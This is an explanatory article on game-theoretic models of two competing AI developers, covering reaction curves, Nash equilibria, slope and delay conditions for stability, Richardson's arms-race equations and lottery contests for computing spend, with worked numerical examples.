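# When two competing AI developers reach a stable equilibrium and when they escalate

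## Two developers, their reaction curves and the meaning of stability

When an AI company builds a data centre, releases a system early or speeds up its research, the return depends partly on what its competitor does, and the competitor faces the same problem. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, gives a way to work out where their responses lead. The two companies may settle at levels of investment and speed that neither wants to change, or they may keep matching each other's increases until a shortage of money or electricity, or an accident, stops them.

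The simplest model has two developers, A and B. Each can choose how much to spend on computing (the chips and data centres that train and run its AI), when to release its next system, or how fast to develop AI. Theorists often put speed on a scale from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Most theoretical work varies one of these choices and holds the others fixed.

### Best responses and reaction curves

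A's best response is the choice that serves A best, given what B does. If B will release in June, A may do best to release in May. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange as a sign that each firm would like to slow down only if its rivals do. If so, each firm's best response is to pause if the other pauses and continue if the other continues.

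A's reaction curve shows A's best response to every level of spending that B might choose. The slope of the curve is A's responsiveness, the amount A changes its spending when B spends one more dollar. If A adds $50 million of computing for every extra $100 million B spends, A's responsiveness is 0.5. Where A's and B's reaction curves cross, each developer's choice is a best response to the other's, and game theorists call this pair of choices a Nash equilibrium. For example, two developers are in a Nash equilibrium if each spends $12 billion and would still choose $12 billion after seeing the other's budget.

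Reaction curves date from 1838, when *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, by the French economist Augustin Cournot, described two owners of identical springs selling water to the same market. Each owner picks a quantity, and the total sets the price. The more one owner sells, the smaller the other's most profitable quantity, so both curves slope downward. One owner picks a quantity, the other picks the best reply, the first revises, and the steps shrink towards the point where the curves cross. Cournot called that point stable because an owner who strays from it comes back through "a series of reactions, constantly declining in amplitude". He also drew the curves crossing the other way round, so that the steps lead away from the crossing, and proved that this could not happen with his springs. It can happen in other markets, depending on how steep the curves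 are.

Reaction curves can slope upward or downward. *Multimarket Oligopoly*, by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, introduced the terms economists now use for the two cases. Choices are strategic complements if a rival's increase makes a developer want to do more, and strategic substitutes if it makes the developer want to do less. *Racing to Ruin* assumes a form of strategic complementarity, in which a more advanced rival never lowers, and may raise, the proportional gain in profit that a firm gets from advancing its own technology. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives a supply-chain example of substitutes, in which firms that build on a provider's AI cut their safety investment when the provider raises its own.

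A reaction curve can also change direction. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models cyberattack and defence. As the defender invests more in AI, the attacker at first invests more too, because there is more defence to erode, and then invests less, because the stronger defence makes attacks unprofitable. "Complements" and "substitutes" therefore describe parts of a curve, and two rivals can move from one part to the other.

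The table below uses invented figures, in billions of dollars a year. Each developer's best response is to spend 6 plus half of what its rival spends.

| If A spends | B's best response is | A's best response to that is | So A will |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 10 | raise its spend |
| 8 | 10 | 11 | raise its spend |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | stay put |
| 16 | 14 | 13 | cut its spend |
| 20 | 16 | 14 | cut its spend |

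The curves cross at 12. Suppose A signs contracts that raise its spending to 20. B responds by spending 16. A's best response to 16 is only 14, B's best response to 14 is 13, and the sequence continues through 12.5 and 12.25 towards 12. The two developers' spending levels are strategic complements, meaning that each spends more when the other does, yet they still settle. Such responses produce a runaway race only if they are strong enough.

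### Does an equilibrium exist, is it stable, is it good?

People who describe an AI race as "an equilibrium" can mean several things. They may mean only that there is a pair of choices that neither developer wants to move away from. They may mean that play returns to that pair after a disturbance. Or they may be arguing about whether the outcome is tolerable. An answer to one of these questions settles very little about the others.

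Existence can fail even with two identical developers. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model developers who invest to raise their win rate, the probability that their language model beats a rival's in a head-to-head comparison. In their example a developer that invests *x* against a rival's *y* earns

1 / (1 + e^(−τ(x − y))) − αx,

where the first term is its chance of winning, τ measures how sharply the comparison separates the two models, and α is the cost of a unit of investment. If τ is greater than 4α, no pair of investments is an equilibrium. When the two are level, a little extra investment raises the chance of winning at the rate τ/4, which is more than it costs, so both want to edge ahead. When they are apart, the one behind does best either to give up or to leap over the leader, never to trail at a distance. And if it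 does give up, the leader relaxes to a level so modest that leaping over it pays again.

When τ is 1 and α is 0.1, the best response to a rival who invests nothing is about 2.1. The best response to 2.1 is 4.1, to 4.1 it is 6.2, and to 6.2 it is 8.3. Against 8.3 the best response is zero, because overtaking would cost more than a certain win is worth. The rival, facing no competition, cuts back to 2.1, and the cycle repeats. On the graph, each reaction curve jumps down to zero before it can meet the other. Raman and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium does exist if the returns to investment diminish fast enough relative to the sharpness of the comparison. Their results concern developers who pick a definite level of investment. An equilibrium in which both randomise can exist where no definite one does, though a board seems unlikely to decide at random whether to approve a data centre.

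An equilibrium is stable if the developers' adjustments to each other return them to it after a small disturbance. Some equilibria also draw them in from much further away. In *The Adversarial Discount*, both sides reach equilibrium from any starting point, however large or unequal their initial investments, provided that they adjust continuously towards their best responses, their spending is bounded and only one equilibrium exists. With several equilibria, this is no longer guaranteed, and where the developers start can determine where they end up.

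A stable equilibrium can be dangerous. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race between two powers, A and B, by giving each a payoff equal to its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive number measuring rivalry. Whatever B does, A gains by having more capability, so A's best response is always full speed. A's reaction curve is therefore a flat line at the maximum, and so is B's. If B slows down for a month by mistake, A does not react, and B returns to full speed at its next decision. The equilibrium is very stable, and there is no escalation because both speeds stay where they are. According to the paper, the danger is that safety work slows capability growth, so both sides cut it to the minimum.

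That conclusion depends on leaving the danger of misaligned AI out of the payoff formula, on the grounds that strategic defeat is immediate and the danger lies in the future. Players who ignore a risk will naturally race into it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this risk. Its two firms choose speeds between zero and one. Once the frontier (the capability level of the more advanced firm) gets ahead of safety, a disaster can occur that permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is neither very low nor very high, the game has two equilibria. In one, both firms race, developing at full speed. In the other, they pace, advancing the frontier only as fast as safety advances. Except at the very edge of this range, both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone, because a rival that always races uses the time to catch up.

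Cournot's spring owners had a different problem. They too would both have earned more by restricting their output together, but that arrangement was not an equilibrium, because either owner could gain for a while by departing from it. Cournot concluded that only "a formal engagement" could sustain it. If two developers are racing but pacing is also an equilibrium, they need some way to switch together, after which neither gains by racing alone. If pacing is not an equilibrium, they need something that binds them for as long as they want it to last. Much of the disagreement about whether companies can slow down voluntarily is about which of these situations they are in.

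Whether an outcome is good also depends on whose interests are counted. Competition between Cournot's two producers lowered the price, which left them poorer and their customers better off. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the firms count only the profits they would lose in a disaster, so the pace that is best for them may still be too fast for everyone else.

### Escalation and an equilibrium that moves

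Escalation, in the strict sense, means that each developer's increases prompt further increases by the other, and the two do not settle at an equilibrium. Rising spending by both developers is weak evidence of escalation, because the equilibrium level of spending can also rise.

The two developers in the table are in equilibrium at 12 each. Suppose the prize then grows because the market for AI turns out larger than either had thought, and each developer now wants to spend 3 more at every level of the rival's spending. Both reaction curves shift up, and they cross at 18. If the two adjust at the same time, each goes from 12 to 15, then to 16.5, then to 17.25. Half of the eventual rise comes directly from the larger prize and half from each developer's response to the other. The increases shrink, so spending settles at the new equilibrium, whereas in a true escalation they would stay the same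 size or grow. An observer who saw only the first increase could not tell whether spending would settle or escalate. If the prize grew again every year, spending would keep rising even though the developers stayed close to equilibrium.

Cheaper computing has a similar effect. When the price of a unit falls, each developer may want so many more units that its bill rises, whatever its rival is doing. This makes the spending record hard to interpret. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that existing estimates of laboratories' spending on research computing do not form a time series, and that no standard price index would suit one, because computing gets cheaper quickly and researchers' wages do not.

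Conditions can also change how fast developers choose to move. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, pacing is an equilibrium in more circumstances, and racing in fewer, when safety research progresses faster, the risk of disaster is higher or firms are more patient. If two firms speed up after safety research stalls, they might be responding to the stall and hardly to each other.

Intriligator and Brito drew the same distinction for military arms races in 1984, in work that *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats as a direct predecessor. They asked when a build-up carries two rivals across a threshold and when it brings them to a stable equilibrium, and they described the answer as regions of stability. On that view, two developers could absorb a small shock but still escalate after a large one.

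### Equilibrium in games that last

Cournot's owners take each other's present output as given and never look ahead, but real developers expect their rivals to respond. Theories of play over time therefore give each developer a strategy, which is a complete plan for what it will do after any course of events. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, define two standard refinements of Nash equilibrium for such games. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the plans form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that nobody expects. This rules out empty threats. For example, A cannot threaten to race without limit if B releases early when A would prefer to slow down once B had done so. A Markov-perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the current state, meaning the facts about the past that still affect what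 the players can do and earn. Maskin and Tirole summarise this idea as "bygones are bygones". In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the state consists of the two firms' capabilities and the level of safety, so B cannot punish A for racing last year except to the extent that the racing affected today's capabilities.

The restriction reduces the number of equilibria and keeps strategies simple, but it also excludes some arrangements that people care about, such as a promise to pace for as long as the other side has always paced. That promise can be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the developer would really carry out the threat behind it, which is to race forever after any breach. But such an equilibrium is not stable in Cournot's sense, because a single breach, even an accidental one, ends the pacing for good.

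### Why two

Assuming only two developers is a simplification, and it is less accurate than it used to be. Raman and colleagues looked at LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the leading and tenth-ranked models fell by 53 percent, and the number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4.

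Cournot extended his equations to any number of producers and found that the price keeps falling as their number rises, but adding producers can also prevent them from reaching equilibrium. *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reviews the classic result for firms that all revise their output at once. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing, so that each firm's best response is half of what remains after subtracting its rivals' output from 12. Two firms that start at 2 each go to 5, then 3.5, then 4.25, and approach the equilibrium of 4. Three firms that start at 2 each go to 4, then back to 2, and keep alternating without ever reaching the equilibrium of 3. Larger numbers of firms are more unstable still, although Liu and colleagues prove that, because output cannot fall below zero, the process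 always ends either in equilibrium or in a cycle of two rounds. If the firms take turns revising their output, they do reach equilibrium.

Other results also hold for more than two developers. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms decide when to permanently stop developing, and they see each other's decisions immediately. With two firms, neither pushes the technology beyond a certain point. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument works for any larger number, because each firm that stops knows that the rest will see it, and so on down to the last firm, which then prefers to stop as well.

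## How steep and how delayed responses can be before play diverges

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each spend $20 billion a year on computing plus 0.6 times whatever the other spends. Each has a responsiveness of 0.6, and their reaction curves cross at $50 billion, because 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 50. One year B raises more money than expected and spends $80 billion. The developers then take turns revising their budgets, starting with A, each choosing its best response to the other's latest figure.

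The table also shows two developers with a steeper responsiveness of 1.1. Each spends 1.1 times what its rival spends, minus 5, so that their curves still cross at 50. All spending figures are in billions of dollars.

| Round | A, slope 0.6 | B, slope 0.6 | A, slope 1.1 | B, slope 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| 1 | 68.0 | 60.8 | 83.0 | 86.3 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 53.9 | 89.9 | 93.9 |
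| 3 | 52.3 | 51.4 | 98.3 | 103.1 |
| 4 | 50.8 | 50.5 | 108.5 | 114.3 |
| 5 | 50.3 | 50.2 | 120.7 | 127.8 |

At slope 0.6, B's excess over 50 shrinks from 30 to 10.8, then to 3.9 and 1.4. At slope 1.1, it grows from 30 to 36.3, then to 43.9 and 53.1, which is escalation in the strict sense. If B had instead cut its spending to 40 at the steeper slope, both developers would have kept cutting until neither spent anything.

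### The slope condition

Call the slope of A's reaction curve *r* and the slope of B's *s*. If B spends *d* more than its equilibrium level, A's best response is *rd* above A's own equilibrium level, and B's best response to that is *srd* above B's. A full round therefore multiplies B's gap by *rs*. The gap dies away if

−1 < rs < 1

and grows if *rs* lies outside that range. In the table, *rs* is 0.36 for the flatter curves and 1.21 for the steeper ones.

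Because only the product of the two responses matters, one developer can overreact without causing a runaway. If A adds two dollars for every extra dollar B spends, but B adds only 30 cents for every extra dollar A spends, the product is 0.6 and their spending settles.

Steep curves may also fail to cross at any positive level of spending, which leaves no feasible equilibrium. If the developers in the first example kept their base of 20 but raised their responsiveness to 1.1, the two lines would meet only at minus 200, and budgets would climb from any starting point.

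Just below the threshold, an equilibrium is stable but very sensitive. If both developers decide to spend one extra dollar whatever the other does, each developer's equilibrium spending rises by 2.5 dollars at a slope of 0.6 and by 20 dollars at 0.95. Recovery is also slow, because at 0.95 a round of responses removes only about a tenth of a disturbance.

Real reaction curves bend, so the condition applies to their slopes where they cross and guarantees recovery only from small disturbances. *Stability of Cournot duopoly games with isoelastic demands and quadratic costs* (2021) uses the condition in this form. It substitutes one firm's response function into the other's and checks that the derivative of the result, which is the product of the two slopes, is below 1 in absolute value. The market it studies has only one equilibrium, which meets the condition at every permitted level of costs.

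### Turns, simultaneous moves and continuous adjustment

If both developers revise at the same time, A's next gap is *r* times B's current gap, and B's next gap is *s* times A's. After two periods, each developer's gap is *rs* times what it was, so the condition is the same as when they take turns.

Checking each pair of players separately does not establish that a larger group is stable. *Dynamics and Stability in Retail Competition* (2015) sets out a version of Cournot's market in which each firm's response to any one rival has a slope of −0.5, so the product of the slopes for any pair is only 0.25. Yet three such firms that revise their output simultaneously can oscillate forever, as in Liu and colleagues' example, because each responds to the combined output of two rivals.

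A developer might also move only part of the way towards its best response, because it doubts the latest figures or cannot hire fast enough. Suppose that in each period both developers close a fraction η of the distance. The condition becomes

1 − 2/η < rs < 1.

Full adjustment, where η is 1, gives back the range from −1 to 1. As η shrinks, the lower limit falls away, and in continuous time, where both developers adjust smoothly at every moment, only *rs* < 1 remains. To see why, write *u* and *v* for the two developers' gaps from equilibrium. Continuous adjustment means that *u* changes at the rate *rv* − *u*, and *v* at the rate *su* − *v*. A disturbance that grows or shrinks at a steady rate λ must then satisfy

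(λ + 1)² = rs.

If *rs* is positive, λ = −1 ± √(*rs*), so both solutions are negative when *rs* is below 1. If *rs* is negative, the solutions are complex numbers with real part −1, so the developers' choices spiral in toward the equilibrium, however large the magnitude of *rs*.

The slopes have opposite signs when one developer responds to higher rival spending by spending more and the other by spending less. Suppose A spends two dollars more for each extra dollar from B, B spends two dollars less for each extra dollar from A, and the curves cross where both spend 50. The product of the slopes is −4. If B moves to 51 and they take turns responding, A goes to 52, B to 46, A to 42, B to 66 and A to 82. B's response would now be negative, so it spends zero, and the two then repeat a cycle in which A alternates between 0 and 250 and B between 0 and 150. If the same developers adjust continuously,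 they spiral back to 50, and after one turn around the equilibrium the disturbance is about 4 percent of its original size.

*The Adversarial Discount* has slopes like these, because its defender always invests more when the attacker does, while its attacker backs off once the defence is strong enough. The paper extends its convergence result for continuous adjustment to rounds with small steps, requiring η < 2/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the square root of the absolute value of *rs*. This condition allows steps that are too large when the slopes have opposite signs and a product of large magnitude. For a product of −4, it allows steps of up to two thirds of the distance to the best response, but play diverges above two fifths.

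*Learning in Markets* (2021) finds the same problem in a contest between two firms. When the firms repeatedly best-respond to each other, their choices oscillate around the only equilibrium. The swings shrink if the firms are similar enough in ability, but grow if one firm's ability is more than 3 + 2√2 (about 5.8) times the other's. Near the equilibrium, the stronger firm's reaction curve slopes upward and the weaker firm's slopes downward, and both get steeper as the firms become more unequal.

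Even when slopes are gentle, an equilibrium can become unstable if a firm adjusts its output too strongly. In *Nonlinear dynamics in the Cournot duopoly game with heterogeneous players*, one firm plays its best response, while the other raises or lowers output according to whether an extra unit would be profitable. The product of the slopes is only 0.25, but if the second firm changes its output too much in response to a given profit signal, it overshoots and the equilibrium becomes unstable.

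Which rule suits AI developers depends partly on their contracts for computing power. Developers can change how much cloud computing they rent from month to month, which is close to continuous adjustment. Building a data centre is a single large decision that a company revisits only after years, so the stricter condition for rounds seems safer there.

### Diminishing returns against the rival's influence

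The slope of a reaction curve comes from two effects on a developer's marginal gain, meaning what it gets from one more dollar of spending after paying for it. A developer stops spending when the marginal gain reaches zero. Suppose A's marginal gain is

20 + 0.6y − x,

where *x* is A's spending and *y* is B's. Each dollar A adds lowers its marginal gain by 1, and each dollar B adds raises it by 0.6. A therefore needs to spend 0.6 dollars more to bring its marginal gain back to zero. In general, the slope is the rival's influence on the marginal gain divided by the strength of the developer's own diminishing returns. The condition *rs* < 1 then says that the two developers' diminishing returns, multiplied together, outweigh their influences on each other, multiplied together.

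Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, turned this idea into a general theorem for any number of players, each of whom may make several choices at once. The theorem's condition, now called diagonal strict concavity, compares any two different sets of choices. For each player, the change in its choice is multiplied by the change in its marginal gain, and the results are added using a fixed positive weight for each player. If the total is always negative, the game has only one equilibrium, and players who continuously move in the direction that raises their payoff reach it from any starting point.

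For two developers with one choice each, the condition holds if

4 w₁w₂d₁d₂ > (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂)²

at every pair of choices, where the *d*'s are the strengths of their own diminishing returns, the *c*'s are the rival's influences, and the *w*'s are the weights. When the *c*'s and *d*'s are constant, the best choice of weights reduces this to *rs* < 1. If the influences have opposite signs, suitable weights make them cancel, which is why a developer that chases and one that retreats still settle under continuous adjustment.

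A game can fail Rosen's test and still have a single equilibrium. In *Generalising diagonal strict concavity property for uniqueness of Nash equilibrium*, Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016) analyse a contest in which two players receive shares of a prize in proportion to their bids. When one player bids nothing, the test's inequality fails for every choice of weights, because the other player already has the whole prize and faces no diminishing returns. The contest still has only one equilibrium, so failing Rosen's test is no evidence that two developers will diverge.

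### Tipping points

Straight lines can cross only once, unless they coincide. When choices are strategic complements, so that both reaction curves slope upward, curves that bend can cross several times. Suppose a developer pays little attention to a rival that spends below $40 billion, reacts strongly between 40 and 60 because leadership of the market now seems at stake, and above 60 has little room left to respond. The best responses might look like this:

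| Rival's spending, *y* | Best response | Slope | Equilibrium in this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 20 + 0.2y | 0.2 | 25 |
| 40 to 60 | 2.2y − 60 | 2.2 | 50 |
| Above 60 | 60 + 0.2y | 0.2 | 75 |

The equilibria at 25 and 75 are stable, since the product of the slopes there is 0.04. At 50 the product is 4.84, so any disturbance grows. If B spends 48, both fall to 25. If B spends 52, A responds with 54.4, B with 59.7, A with 71.3 and B with 74.3, and they settle at 75. The equilibrium at 50 is a tipping point between starting points that lead down and those that lead up.

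Spending rises by 2.4, 5.3, 11.6 and then 3.0. The increase more than doubles twice before it shrinks, so spending can still settle after a few rounds of accelerating increases. In this case, the developers move from one stable equilibrium to another.

Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, prove that games of strategic complements have a lowest and a highest equilibrium, and that players who adapt to each other's past choices end up at or between them. In the example above, that means between 25 and 75. Their examples include arms races, because extra weapons are worth more to a country when its enemy has more. The arms race they model in detail has just one equilibrium, so adaptive players reach it wherever they start.

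These theorems assume that choices have an upper limit. In their survey *Strategic complementarity in games*, Vives and Vravosinos (2024) add that if both players want to raise their choices at the start, best responses climb steadily to an equilibrium. So with a limit, even the steeper pair in the first table stops escalating. If electricity supplies cap each developer at 200, both reach 200 and stay there, in a stable equilibrium. When responses are complements, endless escalation in a linear model therefore represents a climb to a limit that the model omits.

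A gradual change in conditions can remove the lower equilibrium. Suppose the market for AI grows and each developer now wants to spend 5 more at every level of its rival's spending. The low equilibrium rises from 25 to 31.25, while the tipping point falls from 50 to about 46, so a smaller shock can now set off the climb. The tipping point's fall is a sign that it is unstable. Vives and Vravosinos give the general rule, due to the economist Federico Echenique, that an equilibrium is unstable if it fails to rise when conditions favour higher choices. Once the shift exceeds 12, the low equilibrium and the tipping point no longer exist, and spending jumps from about 40 to about 90. If conditions then return to what they were, the developers settle at 75 rather than 25, and their best responses would have to fall by a further 12 before they went back to the low equilibrium.

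When choices are substitutes and play diverges, one rival's spending rises while the other's falls. Suppose both response curves have a slope of −1.1 and again cross at 50. If B spends 60, A cuts to 39, B rises to 62.1 and A cuts to 36.7. This continues until B spends 105 and A spends nothing. Vives and Vravosinos explain that a two-player game of substitutes becomes a game of complements if lower spending by A is counted as a higher choice, so all the results about lowest and highest equilibria apply. This does not work in general with three or more players.

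### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician who wanted to understand the causes of the two world wars, described two countries' armaments, *x* and *y*, with a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two countries' armaments change. Each term on the right has a rough counterpart in AI spending.

| Term | In an arms race | In AI spending |
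|---|---|---|
| *ky*, *lx* | Reaction to the other side's arms | How fast a developer expands because its rival spends more |
| −*ax*, −*by* | Restraint from the cost of one's own arms | Pressure to cut back from a developer's own bills and investors |
| *g*, *h* | Standing hostility, or goodwill if negative | Reasons to expand or contract that have nothing to do with the rival |

In Richardson's equations, A's armaments stop changing when *ax* = *ky* + *g*. This is a straight reaction line with slope *k*/*a*, and B's line has slope *l*/*b*. The equations therefore describe continuous adjustment, in which A approaches its line at speed *a*.

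To find the stability condition, consider a disturbance in which both gaps grow at the same steady rate λ. Substituting it into the equations gives

(λ + a)(λ + b) = kl.

When λ is zero, the left side equals *ab*, and it increases as λ rises. If *kl* is greater than *ab*, some positive λ solves the equation and the disturbance grows. If *kl* is less than *ab*, both solutions are negative and it dies away. The equilibrium is therefore stable if

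ab > kl,

that is, if the product of the restraint coefficients exceeds the product of the reaction coefficients. Dividing by *ab* turns this into the familiar rule that the product of the slopes must be below 1.

With *a* and *b* at 1 per year, *k* and *l* at 0.6, and *g* and *h* at 20, the developers again settle at 50 each. If both start too high by the same amount, the excess halves about every 21 months, while a difference between them halves about every five. If *k* and *l* rise to 1.1, the joint excess grows by about 10 percent a year, but differences still vanish quickly. Two developers with closely matched budgets may therefore be near a stable equilibrium or escalating together.

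The comparison with weapons is weakest at the restraint term, *a*, because computing, unlike missiles, can bring in revenue that pays for more computing. That revenue makes *a* smaller, so escalation is more likely at any given strength of reaction. If the revenue outweighed the costs, *a* would be negative and A's spending would grow even without a rival.

### Delay

Richardson's countries react at once. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, study a version in which both the reaction term and the restraint term depend on armaments as they stood some time τ ago:

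dx/dt = ky(t − τ) − ax(t − τ) + g

and likewise for B. They prove that when *ab* > *kl* the equilibrium is stable if, and only if, the delay is shorter than

π [(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / 4(ab − kl).

For two identical sides, the limit on the delay simplifies to π/(2(*a* + *k*)). With *a* at 1 per year and *k* at 0.6, the limit is 0.98 years, so developers who would settle if they reacted immediately begin to swing back and forth if every reaction takes a year. Faria and Martynyuk correct Hill's earlier analysis of the same equations, which put the limit three times higher.

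The swings begin because developers cut back too late. A developer that has overspent keeps adjusting to last year's smaller bills, and by the time the larger bills take effect, it has gone too far and must cut. It then cuts too much. When the developers are identical, the first swings to appear run in opposite directions, with A's spending high while B's is low. At the stability limit, a full swing lasts four times the delay, or nearly four years in the example.

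In the linear equations, swings grow forever once the limit is passed. Faria and Martynyuk also consider hostility that varies with the size of the arsenals. If hostility levels off as arsenals grow, the likely result just past the limit is a stable cycle of build-up and retreat. If it accelerates, no stable cycle forms nearby and a disturbance can keep growing. By analogy, AI developers whose responses weaken at high spending, because money or electricity runs short, seem more likely to cycle than to escalate without end.

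Faria and Martynyuk draw the political lesson that slow decisions can make peace impossible even when both sides want it. That lesson depends heavily on assuming that each side is slow to feel its own costs. Hofbauer and So (2000), in *Diagonal dominance and harmless off-diagonal delays*, studied systems of this kind in which only the reactions to others are delayed. With two players, the equilibrium is stable for every delay if *ab* is greater than *kl* in absolute value. Under that condition, developers in Richardson's model could learn of each other's spending five years late and still settle, though more slowly, as long as each responded promptly to its own costs.

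The absolute value matters when the reactions have opposite signs. In continuous time, a chasing developer and a retreating one always settle if there is no delay, but some delays will destabilise them once *kl* exceeds *ab* in size. Budgets that change in rounds behave similarly because each developer acts on old information between decisions. The cautious test is therefore whether the product of the slopes lies between −1 and 1, which works for rounds and for any delay in reacting to the rival.

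Restraint has to be stronger if it is also delayed. *Stability in a Linear Delay System Without Instantaneous Negative Feedback* (So, Tang and Zou, 2002) gives a condition that guarantees stability however long each player takes to react to its rival. A player's restraint coefficient multiplied by the delay in its restraint must be below 1.5, and restraint must outweigh reaction by a margin that widens with that delay. In the example with coefficients of 1 and 0.6, each developer can take up to about six and a half months to respond to its own costs, however late it learns about its rival. The true limit may be longer, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Faria and Martynyuk also cover coefficients that change over time. If *a* + *k* never exceeds 1.6 and *k*/*a* never exceeds 0.6, with the same limits for B, a shared delay of under three months is safe.

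These results imply that, for AI spending, a developer's own commitments matter more than its intelligence about rivals. A company that has signed contracts for several years of chips and power cannot cut back when the bills become painful, and this is the kind of delay that turns a stable equilibrium into a cycle.

### Players who look ahead

The main objection to this analysis is that it treats the players as automatons. Richardson, as quoted by Faria and Martynyuk, described people as guided by traditions, "which are fixed, and their instincts, which are mechanical". Like Cournot's spring owners, a developer that follows its reaction curve turn by turn assumes that its rival will stay put, but a real board would notice that this assumption kept turning out wrong.

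Part of the slope condition still applies because it also affects how developers reason about each other's choices. If the developers with slope 0.6 can each spend at most 200, A's best response lies between 20 and 140 whatever B does. B can work this out, so B will choose between 32 and 104. A can work that out too, and will choose between 39.2 and 82.4. Each step of reasoning multiplies the width of the range by 0.6, until only 50 remains. Two developers who know each other's payoffs and trust each other to reason this way can therefore reach the equilibrium without first playing any rounds.

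With slope 1.1 and the same cap, no step of reasoning rules out any spending level from 0 to 200. The developers therefore cannot determine by reasoning alone whether to stay at 50, increase spending to the cap or stop spending. Milgrom and Roberts prove more generally that, with strategic complements, the lowest and highest equilibria that bound adaptive play also bound everything that fully rational players could choose. If there is only one equilibrium, players reach it whether they reason carefully or respond mechanically.

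Foresight changes the outcome more deeply when a developer can commit itself first and expects its rival to respond. Suppose A's payoff is

(20 + 0.6y)x − x²/2 − 40y,

and B's has the same form. The last term is the harm that B's spending does to A. It has no effect on A's reaction curve, because a developer that takes *y* as given cannot do anything about it. But if A moves first and knows that B will spend 20 + 0.6*x*, A has a reason to hold back. Its best choice is 28.6, and B follows with 37.1. Both do better than at 50 each.

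Whether foresight calms a rivalry depends on how the rival responds. Bulow and colleagues showed that an aggressive early move has a strategic drawback when choices are complements, because it provokes the rival, and a strategic benefit when they are substitutes, because the rival retreats. A developer that expects its competitor to retreat will therefore spend more than its reaction curve suggests.

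The balance between own and cross effects also matters when several firms move in sequence. *Equilibrium in the Canonical Stackelberg Triopoly via Response Functions* (2026) models three firms that choose output one after another, with earlier movers anticipating later ones. When a firm's marginal profit falls steeply with its own output, the later responses are weaker and a step-by-step calculation of the equilibrium is more likely to converge. Strong effects between the firms can prevent this. The paper distinguishes convergence of the calculation from the stability of an actual adjustment process. Firms that anticipate one another correctly choose the equilibrium immediately, but if a mistake or surprise moves them away from it, the slopes and delays of their responses again affect whether they return.

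## Computing spend as a contest

How steeply a developer responds to its rival depends on what the two are competing for and what competing costs. Suppose A and B are competing for a market worth V in revenue, and each gets a share proportional to the computing it buys. Economists call this a contest, a game in which players spend to raise their share of a prize or their chance of winning it. The proportional version is called a lottery contest because each unit of computing works like a lottery ticket. *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (Ghosh and Goldberg, 2023) gives Bitcoin mining as a real example, because a miner's chance of collecting the next reward is proportional to its computing power.

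### Deriving the reaction curve

If A buys *x* units of computing, B buys *y*, and each unit costs *c*, A earns

Vx/(x + y) − cx.

One more unit raises A's share by *y*/(*x* + *y*)². A keeps buying until the revenue from that extra share only just covers the price:

Vy/(x + y)² = c.

Solving for *x* gives A's best response,

x = √(Vy/c) − y,

as long as *y* is below V/*c*. If B buys more than that, A does best to buy nothing.

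Let the market be worth $100 billion and a unit of computing cost $1 billion, so that V is 100 and *c* is 1.

| B buys | A's best response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 |
| 9 | 21 |
| 16 | 24 |
| 25 | 25 |
| 36 | 24 |
| 49 | 21 |
| 64 | 16 |
| 81 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

The curve rises and then falls. Against a tiny rival, A can hold most of the market with a few units, and it needs more as B grows. Against a very large rival, another unit barely changes A's share, so A buys fewer. The two developers' purchases are therefore strategic complements for A until B has 25 units, and strategic substitutes after that.

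The slope of the best-response curve is ½√(V/(*cy*)) − 1, which is zero when *y* is V/(4*c*), or 25. The two developers' curves also cross at this point. Each buys 25 units, takes half the market and keeps 25 of the 50 it earns. Both would do better at 5 units each, keeping 45, but if one buys 5, the other keeps the most by buying about 17.

The top of the hump coincides with the equilibrium because of how A's revenue depends on its market share. If *s* is A's share, A's extra revenue from one more unit is V*s*(1 − *s*)/*x*. The product *s*(1 − *s*) is largest when *s* is one half, and it hardly changes near that point. A small move by B away from a tie therefore has almost no effect on what another unit is worth to A.

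With both slopes at zero, the tie easily meets the condition for stability. If B jumps to 64, A cuts to 16, B returns to 24 and A goes to 24.99. Ghosh and Goldberg prove that two developers with equal costs who take turns return to equilibrium from any starting point. Near the tie, each move roughly squares the remaining error as a fraction of the prize, so a gap of 1 shrinks to 0.01 in one move. A has no best response to a rival that buys nothing, because any purchase, however small, wins the whole market and a smaller one would be cheaper. Ghosh and Goldberg therefore assume that A buys some small fixed quantity in that case.

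Escalation in the strict sense cannot happen here. Neither developer's best response is ever above 25, so neither can provoke the other into spending more than that.

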